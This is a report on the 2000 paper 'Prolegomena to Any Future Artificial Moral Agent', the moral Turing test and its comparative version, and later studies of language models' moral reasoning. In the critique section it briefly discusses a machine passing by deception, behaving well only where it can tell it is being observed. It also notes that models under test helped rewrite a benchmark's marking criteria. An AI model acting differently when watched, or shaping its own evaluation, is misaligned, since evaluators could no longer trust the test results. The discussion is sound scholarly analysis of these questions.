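# Jason Zinser and "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000)

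## The authors and the problem they set themselves

"Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" is an eleven-page philosophy paper about how a machine could come to act morally and how anyone could tell that it did. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, all of the philosophy department at Texas A&M University, published it in 2000 in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The title borrows from Immanuel Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), in which Kant asked whether metaphysics could be a science.

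The paper is an early work of machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines capable of moral decisions. Later researchers often cite it for the moral Turing test, an adaptation of Alan Turing's idea that a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Peter Danielson, in the encyclopedia article *Turing Tests*, recommended it as a "thorough consideration" of the ethical side of Turing's test. Zinser is the hardest of its three authors to identify, because his career has gone in another direction.

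Zinser took his first degree, in psychology and philosophy, at the University of Wisconsin-Stevens Point, followed by an M.A. in philosophy at Texas A&M and a Ph.D. at Florida State University. He began teaching at Stevens Point in 2015 and is an associate professor there. His UW-Stevens Point profile gives his research interests as the history and philosophy of biology and environmental ethics. It lists five publications: a 2007 chapter on *The Daily Show*, three entries in a 2009 Harvard University Press volume on evolution (on memes, altruism and chance), and a 2018 commentary on moral externalism in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The pieces on altruism and externalism are closest to the subject of the 2000 paper, since both touch on human morality. None of the five is about AI, and the 2000 paper is not listed.

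Allen's curriculum vitae lists Zinser among his master's students at Texas A&M, with the date 2000, so Zinser probably worked on the paper as a graduate student. There is no known statement by Zinser alone about the risks of AI. There is also no known account of which parts of the paper were his, so this report attributes its ideas to all three authors.

In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, Allen recalled how the project began. An AI journal had just invited him to write an article, and he knew of a list of problems that philosophers could help with, drawn up by a leading figure in AI whom he did not name. One of the problems was how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen was a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken many postgraduate courses in computer science. He was not an ethicist, so he first talked to Varner,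 a colleague who was, and Varner agreed to be a co-author. Allen did not mention Zinser in this account.

His opening question was a technical one: could a computer actually carry out an ethical theory such as Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's?

### Two theories a computer might follow

Bentham founded modern utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. For Bentham that meant the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, summed across everyone the act affects, animals included. A machine applying this principle would list its options and the outcomes that might follow from each. For each option, it would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. It would then pick the option with the highest total. The total for an act *a* is its expected utility, EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over the possible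 outcomes *o*.

Formosa and Ryan, a philosopher and a computer scientist at Macquarie University in Australia, defend moral machines in *Making Moral Machines*. They give a deliberately crude example of a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer. This is the formula with nearly everything removed, since every collision is certain and every person counts as one unit.

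Kant's theory instead begins with the principle on which a person acts, which he called a maxim. The test is whether everyone could act on that maxim without contradiction. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would no longer get anyone a loan. The maxim therefore fails, however much good the loan might do. A Kantian machine would have to state the maxim behind each possible action and test it before acting.

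The two theories also differ on how much an observer can learn from conduct. A utilitarian can judge an act by its effects. Kant held that a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers does what duty requires but deserves no moral credit, because he acts for the wrong reason. A utilitarian could therefore rate two machines with identical behaviour as moral equals when a Kantian might not, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to test a machine's morals from the outside.

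### What counts as an artificial moral agent

An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a machine or program that its makers have built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. Plenty of machines have moral effects without meeting that description. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor drew the distinctions that the field now commonly uses:

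- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Formosa and Ryan's example is a kettle that can burn your hand.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers have constrained it. A cash machine pays out the correct sum because programmers hard-coded it to do so, and it contains no representation of honesty. It resembles Kant's shopkeeper, minus the self-interest.
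- An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations internally and works out from them what to do.
- A *full ethical agent* is an explicit one that also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something.

Formosa and Ryan reserve the term AMA for explicit and full ethical agents. They point to early systems that come close to being explicit ethical agents, each within a single domain. MedEthEx, by Michael and Susan Anderson, advises doctors on dilemmas such as weighing a patient's privacy against the duty of care. Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor applies the rules of war to an autonomous weapon.

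Philosophers disagree about whether an explicit agent can be called "moral" if it isn't conscious. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* describes two positions. Some philosophers hold that moral agency requires only behaviour that conforms to moral requirements, while others hold that a moral agent must be accountable for at least some of its conduct. On a common view, accountability requires free will or the ability to choose whether to act. A program that follows every moral rule may still not be a moral agent on that stricter view.

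Allen, Varner and Zinser left open whether a machine could be conscious. They proposed a test of what a machine says or does, which a judge can apply without a theory of consciousness. Allen gave his own reasons ten years later. He thought nobody understood consciousness or free will well enough to say whether engineers could build them. Machines were already approving credit card transactions, allocating hospital resources and guarding national borders, often without direct human oversight. Allen was less interested in whether this was "really" decision making than in whether such machines could weigh ethically relevant factors.

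This is a sound way to choose what to work on first, because a hospital's allocation program affects the same patients whether or not it has an inner life. But it leaves open who is responsible for a bad decision. One objection to the name is that calling a machine an "agent" may help people shed responsibility for their own technology. Allen took this seriously, and replied that the phrase "artificial moral agent" is jarring enough that it might put users on their guard. The word "artificial", as in "artificial sweetener", was meant to mark the machine as an engineered product and keep its makers' role in view.

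That reply rests on a guess about psychology, for which Allen offered no evidence. Elsewhere in the same interview he gave a reason to doubt it. If a robot such as Kismet, which was built at MIT and has an expressive face, looks sad in response to a sad person, the person may credit it with more empathy than it has. People who attribute feelings to a machine this readily may also overlook an adjective.

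### Whether anyone should build them

The authors explain their motivation in the abstract of the 2000 paper. AI was moving toward fully autonomous agents, and a robot that can do useful things on its own can also harm people and other sentient beings. They suggested that the most important task for designers of intelligent machines may be to make them able to assess such effects and act accordingly.

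"Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" identifies two obstacles to building a moral machine: ethicists disagree about moral theory, and computers are limited in what they can calculate. It argues that designers have no comfortable standard to aim for. Humans regularly do wrong, and people may not accept from a machine what they tolerate from each other, so human-like conduct, the obvious target, may not be good enough. A morally perfect machine would avoid that objection, but moral perfection may be impossible to compute. In that case, an acceptable machine would have to behave better than humans but less than perfectly, and neither utilitarianism nor Kantian ethics specifies where in that range it should fall.

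All this assumes that building AMAs is a good idea. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that no one had shown this. They wrote that the usual motives for developing moral machines "do not withstand closer inspection", and they asked machine ethicists for better ones. They defined an AMA as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, in a way that goes beyond decisions about safety and security. Formosa and Ryan take the paper's emphasis on safety to mean that engineers should build nothing more advanced than Moor's implicit agents, which are designed to be reliable and harmless but do no ethical reasoning.

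This bears directly on the reason Allen, Varner and Zinser gave. If the problem is that a robot might injure someone, the ordinary remedy is a sensor and a cut-off switch, not teaching the robot ethics.

Allen's interview offers the basis for an answer. In a closed setting, where a machine has few options, designers can foresee the situations it will meet and fix an acceptable response to each. In an open setting they cannot, so the machine must itself detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. His hospital example shows the problem more clearly than a robot arm would. A program that allocates scarce treatment has no safe output, since every allocation favours some patients over others and switching the program off leaves all of them waiting. A critic can still say that people should make such decisions, and Allen's observation that machines were already making them does not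 show that they ought to. It supports only the claim that where people have already handed such a decision to a machine, a machine that can take harms into account is better than one that cannot.

Formosa and Ryan went further and set out to defend the project as a whole. They collected nine arguments against AMAs, four of them from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and examined seven reasons in favour that those two critics had rejected.

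One of the nine is that AMAs are impossible because nobody can state ethics in computational form. Formosa and Ryan answer that computers learned to play Go expertly even though nobody could write down explicit rules for doing so. The comparison helps against the claim of impossibility because it shows that a computer can learn a skill nobody can define. It is weaker as a forecast that computers will learn ethics, because a Go program can play millions of games and learn from an agreed way of scoring them, which morality lacks. A system that learns from human moral judgements can only be as good as those judgements.

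Another objection, which is also the first of the two obstacles in the 2000 abstract, is that ethicists do not agree, so there is no theory to program. Formosa and Ryan reply that ethicists agree on a great deal. Every plausible theory forbids killing for fun, and there are widely accepted rules to work from in war and medicine, where something like AMAs already exists. Allen had made much the same point in 2010, when he said that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. He added that they may still disagree about what counts as a harm and when it is acceptable to cause one. This disagreement is a bigger problem than he allowed, because agreement is firmest on acts that an implicit agent could simply be barred from performing, and weaker in cases like hospital allocation, which are the ones that call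 for an explicit agent.

The strangest objection is that people want robots as instruments, and it would be wrong to keep a moral agent as a slave. Formosa and Ryan answer that most robots, such as vacuum cleaners, need no moral capacities, and that a simple explicit agent like their lane-counting car has no moral status to violate. A conscious machine with free will would have rights, but they argue that this only rules out mistreating it, not creating it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have them. This analogy is weaker than the rest of the reply, because parents do not usually have children to sell their labour, while a manufacturer would make robots for that purpose. The objection has little force for machines without consciousness, which are the ones Formosa and Ryan mainly defend.

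They conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing AMAs responsibly. They also drop the blanket question and ask instead which kinds of AMA are appropriate, in which settings and for what purposes. On those terms, the 2000 paper's argument from harm is strongest for machines that work in open settings, with little supervision, on decisions where every available option hurts someone.

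## The moral Turing test and its comparative version

A hospital that lets a program allocate beds needs a way to check whether the program weighs harms acceptably. Allen, Varner and Zinser looked for one in Alan Turing's work. In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The computer does well if the questioner misidentifies them often enough.

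Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because people define thinking in too many ways for the question to be answered. Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, points out that morality poses the same problem because philosophers do not agree on what it is.

### From conversation to comparison

The simplest adaptation, the original moral Turing test (MTT), restricts the game to conversations about morality. Judges talk with a human and a machine, and if they cannot identify the machine at better than chance, then it "is, on this criterion, a moral agent", in the paper's words. Nobody running the test has to decide whether Bentham or Kant was right, because the judges only have to say which speaker is the machine, and that question has a definite answer.

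Testing morality through conversation favours whoever is good at giving reasons. A psychopath who knows what decent people say could do very well. Stahl doubted that every human would pass, because some people argue badly even though everyone around them considers them moral. A judge might easily mistake a kind but inarticulate nurse for the machine.

Stahl also thought that computers would fail for a deeper reason. He imagined someone pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. The push might have saved her from a reckless skater, she might have asked for it, or the person might have wanted a lorry to hit her. He argued that no algorithm can settle in advance which of the countless facts about a situation matter morally. People can tell because they grow up sharing a world with others, and a computer would need something similar, including a body and emotions. He did not expect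 a computer to pass the test soon. Language models now discuss cases like this fluently without having grown up among people. Either they have learned the relevant meanings another way, or fluent moral talk does not require them, in which case the conversational test is easier than he supposed.

The 2000 paper offers a second design to shift attention from talk to conduct. Judges read pairs of descriptions of actual, morally significant acts, one performed by a human and one by an AMA, with every detail that would identify the agents removed. The machine fails if judges pick it out at better than chance. Allen, Wallach and Smit quoted this action-based version in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) when they presented the field to engineers.

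The old lady example raises a problem here too, because a judge can't evaluate "pushed a woman into the road" unless the description mentions the skater. Whoever writes the descriptions decides which facts are relevant, and so makes part of the moral judgment before the judge begins.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw a different fault, which is that judges might recognise the machine because it consistently behaves better than a human would in the same situation. A machine could then fail because it never took a bribe, which is an absurd result for a test of morals.

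In their comparative moral Turing test (cMTT), the judge therefore says whether one agent is less moral than the other, rather than which one is the machine. The machine passes if judges do not report it as the less moral one, so good behaviour can no longer count against it.

The cMTT brings back, through its judges, the disagreement over ethical theory that the original MTT sidestepped. Judges in the MTT had to identify the machine, a question with a correct answer, but judges in the cMTT must decide which agent is less moral, and there may be no answer they all accept. If a machine tells a dying patient a comforting lie and a human doctor tells the truth, a utilitarian judge could rate the doctor as less moral, while a Kantian judge could choose the machine. Using a large panel smooths out individual quirks, but the result then measures prevailing opinion.

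### Ten pairs of acts

Suppose a judge reads ten pairs of descriptions for each of three machines. The judge picks out Machine A in five of its ten pairs. Tossing a coin would do as well on average, so Machine A passes the action-based MTT.

The judge identifies Machine B in nine of the ten pairs, each time by correctly supposing that the agent who behaved noticeably better was the machine. In the tenth, the two acts seem equally good and the judge guesses wrong. Ten guesses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of these have exactly nine right answers and one has all ten, so a judge who was only guessing would get nine or more right with probability 11/1024, or about 1%. Machine B therefore fails the MTT, but it passes the cMTT because the judge never found it less moral than the human.

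A judge who expected less of machines, and so assumed that the better act was always the human's, would have given nine wrong answers out of ten, and Machine B would have passed the MTT with the same conduct. The MTT score therefore depends partly on what judges believe about machines.

Ten pairs is also a small sample. Guessing alone produces eight or more correct answers about 5% of the time, so an examiner might require nine as evidence that a judge can spot the machine. But a judge who can spot it seven times in ten will still score eight or fewer about 85% of the time, so the machine would usually pass. Turing compared the questioner's performance with performance in another game rather than with chance. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, he asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman. A moral version would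 compare how well judges tell a machine from a human with how well they tell one kind of human from another.

Machine C is the awkward case. In nine pairs it does slightly better than the human, for instance by pointing out to a customer that a cheaper product would do. In the tenth it drives past an injured man, who dies, because stopping would have delayed a delivery. The human in that pair stopped. Whether Machine C passes the cMTT depends on how the examiner adds up the cases:

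| Scoring rule | Machine C's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count the pairs | Better in nine, worse in one | Passes |
| Allow no act worse than the human's | Worse in one | Fails |
| Weigh each difference (+1 for each small kindness, −20 for the death) | 9 − 20 = −11 | Fails |

The weights are arbitrary. If the death counted for −5 instead, the total would be +4 and Machine C would pass. Utilitarians reason by adding up gains and losses, while a ban on any worse act is closer to an ethics of strict duties. An examiner who picks a scoring rule therefore takes a side in the dispute that the original test was meant to avoid. Counting pairs is surely the wrong choice for a machine that can kill people, since enough small courtesies could then outweigh a death.

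### Whether human conduct is a high enough standard

Even with a sensible scoring rule, a machine could pass the cMTT while doing a fair amount of harm, because the test only requires it to be no worse than a human.

Driverless trains offer some evidence that the public wants more than parity. London Underground first tested them in April 1964, and engineers insist that they are safer than trains with human drivers. Allen and colleagues reported that more than four decades later, computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, but human drivers were still in the cabs. Some of the resistance came from rail workers who feared for their jobs, and the rest came from passengers who did not fully believe the safety claims. Allen and colleagues felt sure that most passengers would still prefer human judgement in a crisis, but this was their impression rather than a survey result. Distrusting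 a safety record is also not quite the same as demanding a higher standard.

A better argument for a high standard, which does not depend on public opinion, is that a faulty program can harm far more people than a careless doctor. The doctor harms their own patients, but a program installed in a hundred hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them, possibly for months before anyone notices the pattern.

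But a demanding standard can also harm people. If a program allocates beds somewhat better than the overworked staff who do it now, rejecting it because it falls short of an ideal leaves patients with the worse system. The cMTT can accommodate both concerns because the examiner chooses the human to compare with the program. A hospital could choose a well-run ethics committee that has time to deliberate, which would set a much higher standard than a tired administrator at the end of a shift.

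### Imitation and hidden reasoning

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argued that no test of this kind is enough for judging an autonomous system. They start from the objection that the MTT rewards resembling a human rather than being good. A machine that could be scrupulously honest might pass by being only as honest as most people. This is a sound criticism of the conversational and action-based tests. It is much weaker against the cMTT, which does not penalise a machine for being recognisable as one, although a machine that could do better than humans can still pass by equalling them.

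They also object that a machine could pass by deception. In the conversational test it practically has to, since truthfully saying what it is would give it away. Using a written record of anonymous acts removes the need to lie about being a machine, but a machine that can tell which acts the judges will read can behave well in those and differently in the rest. Testers could draw the acts at random from its ordinary work without warning, but this helps only to the extent that the machine cannot tell when someone is recording.

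The objection from hidden reasoning is harder to answer. Imagine that the bed-allocation program always favours the youngest patient. In ten test cases the youngest patient happens to be the one most likely to benefit, so all ten decisions look excellent. In the eleventh case the youngest patient has no chance of recovery, and the program gives that patient the bed anyway. No judge could have predicted this from the first ten decisions.

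Allen, Varner and Zinser observed that, for a Kantian, a good AMA must have particular cognitive processes built into the way it makes decisions. A defender of their tests can reply that people also judge each other by conduct, since they can't observe anyone else's reasoning. They do, but people are built alike and raised in similar ways, so ten good decisions by a doctor are a fair guide to the eleventh. A program may have made its ten good decisions through a process no human would use. Testing it on more cases, including stranger ones, reduces the risk that its next decision will be bad but doesn't remove it.

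Arnold and Scheutz would rely on verification instead. They want designers to make a system transparent and have it represent explicitly how it uses norms to decide, so that others can check its reasoning. An inspector who could read the rule "favour the youngest" in the allocation program would catch the mistake before it harmed any patient.

Verification has limits too. Somebody must still choose the norms, and ethicists disagree about them. A verified program will carry out even a bad rule. The method also suits systems with readable rules far better than systems that have learned their behaviour from data. In a hospital, verification shows whether the program follows its rules, while comparing its decisions with those of good human staff may reveal that the rules were wrong.

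### Talk and action

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, extend the objection to the test's reliance on talk by distinguishing attributing morality from performing moral acts. A man can correctly say that it is good of Mr X to help Mr Y and never help anyone himself. They hold that morality is mainly a matter of what an agent does, which the conversational MTT does not examine because it tests only whether a machine can apply moral words correctly.

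The argument is persuasive so far, and it is close to the reason the 2000 paper moved from conversation to actions. But Thomas and Hussain extend it to the action-based version because, they say, judges there see only descriptions of acts, not the acts themselves. In their account, the interrogator gives the participants descriptions and asks the machine for a moral verdict.

This objection misunderstands the design of the action-based test. The judge reads descriptions of things the human and the machine have actually done, so a machine that only talked would have no acts to submit. The descriptions are like witness statements in a trial, which concern the defendant's conduct even though the jury did not see it. The objection leaves only a practical worry about whether the descriptions are accurate and complete. Better records would help with that, and so would letting judges watch the machine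 at work.

### Morality without conscience

In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers (2011) objects to what the test might do to the idea of morality. He begins with the word "thinking". Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In Beavers's account, computer science and cognitive science helped bring this about by treating thinking as computation, and the concept lost thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom in the process. He remarks that his phone is smart, but he does not take that to mean it is wise.

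Beavers fears that the word "moral" will be redefined in the same way. The moral Turing test (MTT) looks only at outward performance. If passing it is enough to make something a moral agent, then moral agents don't need conscience, intention or an inner life. Engineers have good reason to adopt this definition, because it describes something they can build. Once they do, nothing separates James Moor's explicit ethical agents from his full ones, and the inner sanctions that hold people to account begin to seem optional. Beavers calls the result a form of ethical nihilism.

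The argument is weakest where it moves from a test for machines to a new definition of morality for everybody. An examiner can use good conduct as a sign that a machine is fit for a job without holding that conduct is all there is to being moral. Allen and colleagues made this distinction themselves in 2006, when they described their project as getting artificial agents to act "as if" they were moral agents. The 2000 paper is less careful, because it says that a machine that passes the test is a moral agent by that criterion, and Beavers has a fair complaint about that wording.

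His own example also counts against the prediction. People have called phones smart for years, yet he and his readers can still see that a phone is not wise. "Moral" may lose its older meaning more easily, particularly if companies find the word useful in advertising, but that is a reason to use the label carefully, not to stop comparing how machines behave.

### Bohn and Proudfoot on behaviour

The most recent dispute is about whether behaviour can ever be enough. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) defends the MTT as a behavioural test, and a good sufficiency test, for an artificial intelligence acting morally. On this reading, passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally, but failing does not show that it doesn't. This answers the problem of Machine B, which failed the MTT because it behaved too well. A counterexample to the test would have to be a machine that passes without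 acting morally.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written extensively on Turing, replied the same year in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. She considered the discussion timely because autonomous systems can already do harm and the public seems willing to take moral advice from language models. But she opposed the attempt to make the test purely behavioural. She argued that if the Turing test examines only behaviour, it is an equally poor test of intelligence and moral agency.

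Her reply draws on a long-running dispute about what Turing meant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three interpretations. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success in the game is only evidence that a machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Proudfoot defends the third, the response-dependence view, which holds that a machine thinks if the people who play the game with it react to it as a thinking thing. She argues in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that the other two conflict with what Turing wrote about intelligence in 1948 and 1952. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", and thought that whether a machine counts as intelligent depends as much on us as on the machine.

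If she is right about Turing, defenders of a purely behavioural MTT cannot cite him in support. The test could still be a good one, since Bohn could be right about morality even if Turing never held such a view of thinking. The response-dependence view may not suit morality any better, because people respond warmly to a robot with a sad face and to a charming fraud who is deceiving them.

Bohn answered her in a three-page note, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Antipov (2025), who examined modified versions of the test with bioethics in mind, still lists the older worries about imitation and the machine's lack of understanding among their difficulties.

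The two philosophers disagree partly because Bohn defends a test of *acting morally*, while Proudfoot criticises a test of *moral agency*. Kant's shopkeeper, who gives correct change out of self-interest, shows how the two can differ. If acting morally means doing what is right, the shopkeeper acts morally every day, and enough good conduct could show that a machine does too. If it means doing right for the right reason, no amount of good conduct can settle whether the shopkeeper or a machine acts morally, so Bohn's test is not sufficient.

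The inductive view seems the safest to apply to machines. On that view, passing the test is evidence, and its strength depends on how many acts the judges saw, how varied those acts were, and whether the machine could tell that anyone was watching. If a bed-allocation program has made thousands of good decisions, including some in unusual cases, a hospital has solid grounds to expect more of them, but almost no grounds to think the program could deserve blame if one went wrong.

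## What happened when language models were tested

For more than twenty years, nobody seems to have systematically tried the tests proposed in 2000. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they adapted both the MTT and the cMTT to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old.

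### GPT-4 against undergraduates

The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain, in a few sentences each, why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five acts were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer to the same question. They asked GPT-4 to stay under 600 characters, and they cut phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets of answers.

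A representative sample of US adults then read the ten pairs side by side. Of the 299 who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They did not know that a machine had written half the answers, and only seven guessed this unprompted. For each pair, they said which answer, if either, was better on each of ten qualities.

The median participant favoured GPT-4 by three pairs out of ten on intelligence. The lead was two pairs on rationality and on which answer they agreed with, and one pair on virtue, trustworthiness, fairness and which author seemed the better person. There was no clear difference on compassion, emotion or bias. These results are consistent with GPT-4 passing the cMTT, although its lead was small on virtue, the quality closest to what that test measures.

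The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71% of the time on average, and four in five were right on more than half the pairs. With 286 participants, chance is not a plausible explanation, so GPT-4 failed the MTT.

Allen, Varner and Zinser had worried about this combination of results, in which a machine fails the MTT because its answers are too good. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that this may be what happened, but their own figures give some reason to doubt it. If participants recognized GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, they should have identified it most often where its lead was largest. Its lead was larger on the harmful acts, yet participants identified it slightly more often on the breaches of convention (about 73% against 70%). Style is a simpler explanation. GPT-4's answers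 averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants said the answers differed in length. The same share mentioned word choice. They said so only after learning that a machine was involved, so their accounts may be partly hindsight.

The study's larger limitation is that it did not test conduct. GPT-4 explained why armed robbery is wrong, which almost nobody disputes, so participants were probably comparing how well the two authors explained themselves. Unlike Turing's questioner, participants could not ask follow-up questions. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The 2000 paper's action-based test would have required a record of GPT-4's actions.

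### How style and suspicion affect judges

A second experiment shows how much results on the MTT depend on style. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test: Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment in Moral Decision-Making*, used two models from OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 family. Thirty people and the models answered yes or no to 60 scenarios and justified their answers. The researchers then asked 230 other people to judge whether a human or an AI had written each response, and paid them five cents for every correct guess. These judges were right 64% of the time with the earlier model and 71% with the later one. One clue was the word "appropriate", which the models tended to copy from the question.

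The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the earlier model's responses to make them shorter, add a few typing errors and imitate human examples. Judges' rate of correct identification fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Their relative agreement with the human and machine responses did not change significantly. The rewriting therefore brought the model closer to passing the MTT without making its moral judgements more acceptable, which supports Arnold and Scheutz's complaint that the test rewards imitation.

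Judges agreed more with the human responses on everyday questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. They agreed more with the models' responses on dilemmas about doing harm in person, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. In every type of scenario, they agreed less with responses they *believed* an AI had written. Judges may be prejudiced against machines, or they may conclude that a human wrote the responses they like. Either way, a fair cMTT needs judges who do not suspect that a machine is involved, as in the first stage of the GPT-4 study.

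*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had incentives at stake. Admiring a machine's moral reasoning may therefore affect conduct less than Aharoni and colleagues feared. They were concerned that people who admired it might act on bad advice from the machine.

### When irrelevant detail surrounds the facts

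Both of these experiments used short cases in which almost every sentence mattered. Real situations contain many irrelevant details, and part of acting well is noticing the relevant ones. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five tasks: noticing the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement and recognising what further information would help.

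The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first experiment, the models and 22 lay people responded to 12 cases taken from published research. The researchers kept the best lay response to each case and the first response from each model. 590 judges then compared the responses in pairs on each of the five tasks.

A Bradley–Terry model converts such comparisons into a score β for each competitor. The probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)). The researchers set the lay score at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its response to the lay one about 58% of the time.

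No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. The models' advantage was clearest in identifying relevant features and recognising missing information, and smallest in giving reasons, where only GPT-4o did better than lay people.

Published cases make a model look more capable than it is, because they may have been in its training data and their writers have already removed most of the irrelevant detail. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore started with unpublished narratives, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher chose the 12 best cases. This time the researchers also collected responses from professional philosophers, and 586 new judges compared the results.

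The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the share of comparisons each model would win against the lay response.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

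The models that had outperformed lay people on this task no longer did, and three models did worse than lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also significantly worse at weighing the features. The models did about as well as lay people at giving reasons and reaching a judgement, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at recognising missing information. The models mainly struggled to find the facts that mattered, but reasoned roughly as well as people once they had some facts to work with.

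Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but it is modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about four comparisons in ten. The second experiment also used new cases and added irrelevant detail, so the models may have lost their lead because the detail distracted them or because they could no longer draw on cases they had seen in training. Adding irrelevant detail to the old cases, or removing it from the new ones, could separate these explanations.

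The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the tasks. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday problems, or it may help in ways the lay judges could not see. If the judges missed a real difference, their ratings are a poor measure of moral skill in models too. That would be a problem for the cMTT, because a hospital that wanted to hold a program to the standard of a good ethics committee might need experts as judges as well.

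### Newer models

Seth Lazar, one of the researchers behind that study, has since co-written a more optimistic paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It concerns MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of points that a good answer should cover. Even strong models earned only about 60–75% of the available marks. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote checklists while the models wrote open-ended answers.

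They asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, these covered far more of the philosophers' points than the models' ordinary answers did:

| Model | Checklist | Open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the checklists from Llama 3.1 8B, a very small model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Small models may encode nearly as much knowledge about ethics as large ones, or a long list may be an easy way to match somebody else's points. Identifying a consideration is also easier than giving it the right weight in a decision.

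Zhu and Lazar also concluded that 44% of the philosophers' marking criteria were too specific under MoReBench's own rules, by which a criterion should describe something that most good answers would include. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%. However, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, so two of the models under test had helped to relax the marking scheme.

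Zhu and Lazar's most persuasive point is that no humans wrote open-ended answers to the same dilemmas, so a score of 70% could be above or below the human level. The original result is therefore weak evidence that models reason badly. Zhu and Lazar accept that their own result does not establish that models reason well outside structured dilemmas. They cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A similar weakness appeared in the experiment with cluttered cases, and a checklist for a tidy dilemma would not reveal it.

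### What the tests usually leave out

Most tests of language models' moral competence use tidy dilemmas. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that reported such tests and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases. It found only two that placed a model in an interactive setting where its choices affected what happened next, and only one that gave models raw information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details themselves. A program that allocates hospital beds would have to do this routinely, because patient records don't spell out the moral dilemma.

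Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information before judging. This ability matters in cases like Stahl's old lady, where the right response to "he pushed her into the road" is to ask why. Snoswell and colleagues attribute the scarcity of such tests partly to format, since most tests present a case once and require an immediate answer.

Most of the papers (52) scored models against a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid online workers. This method works for clear cases such as armed robbery, but not for problems on which reasonable people disagree. Only seven papers used some form of moral Turing test.

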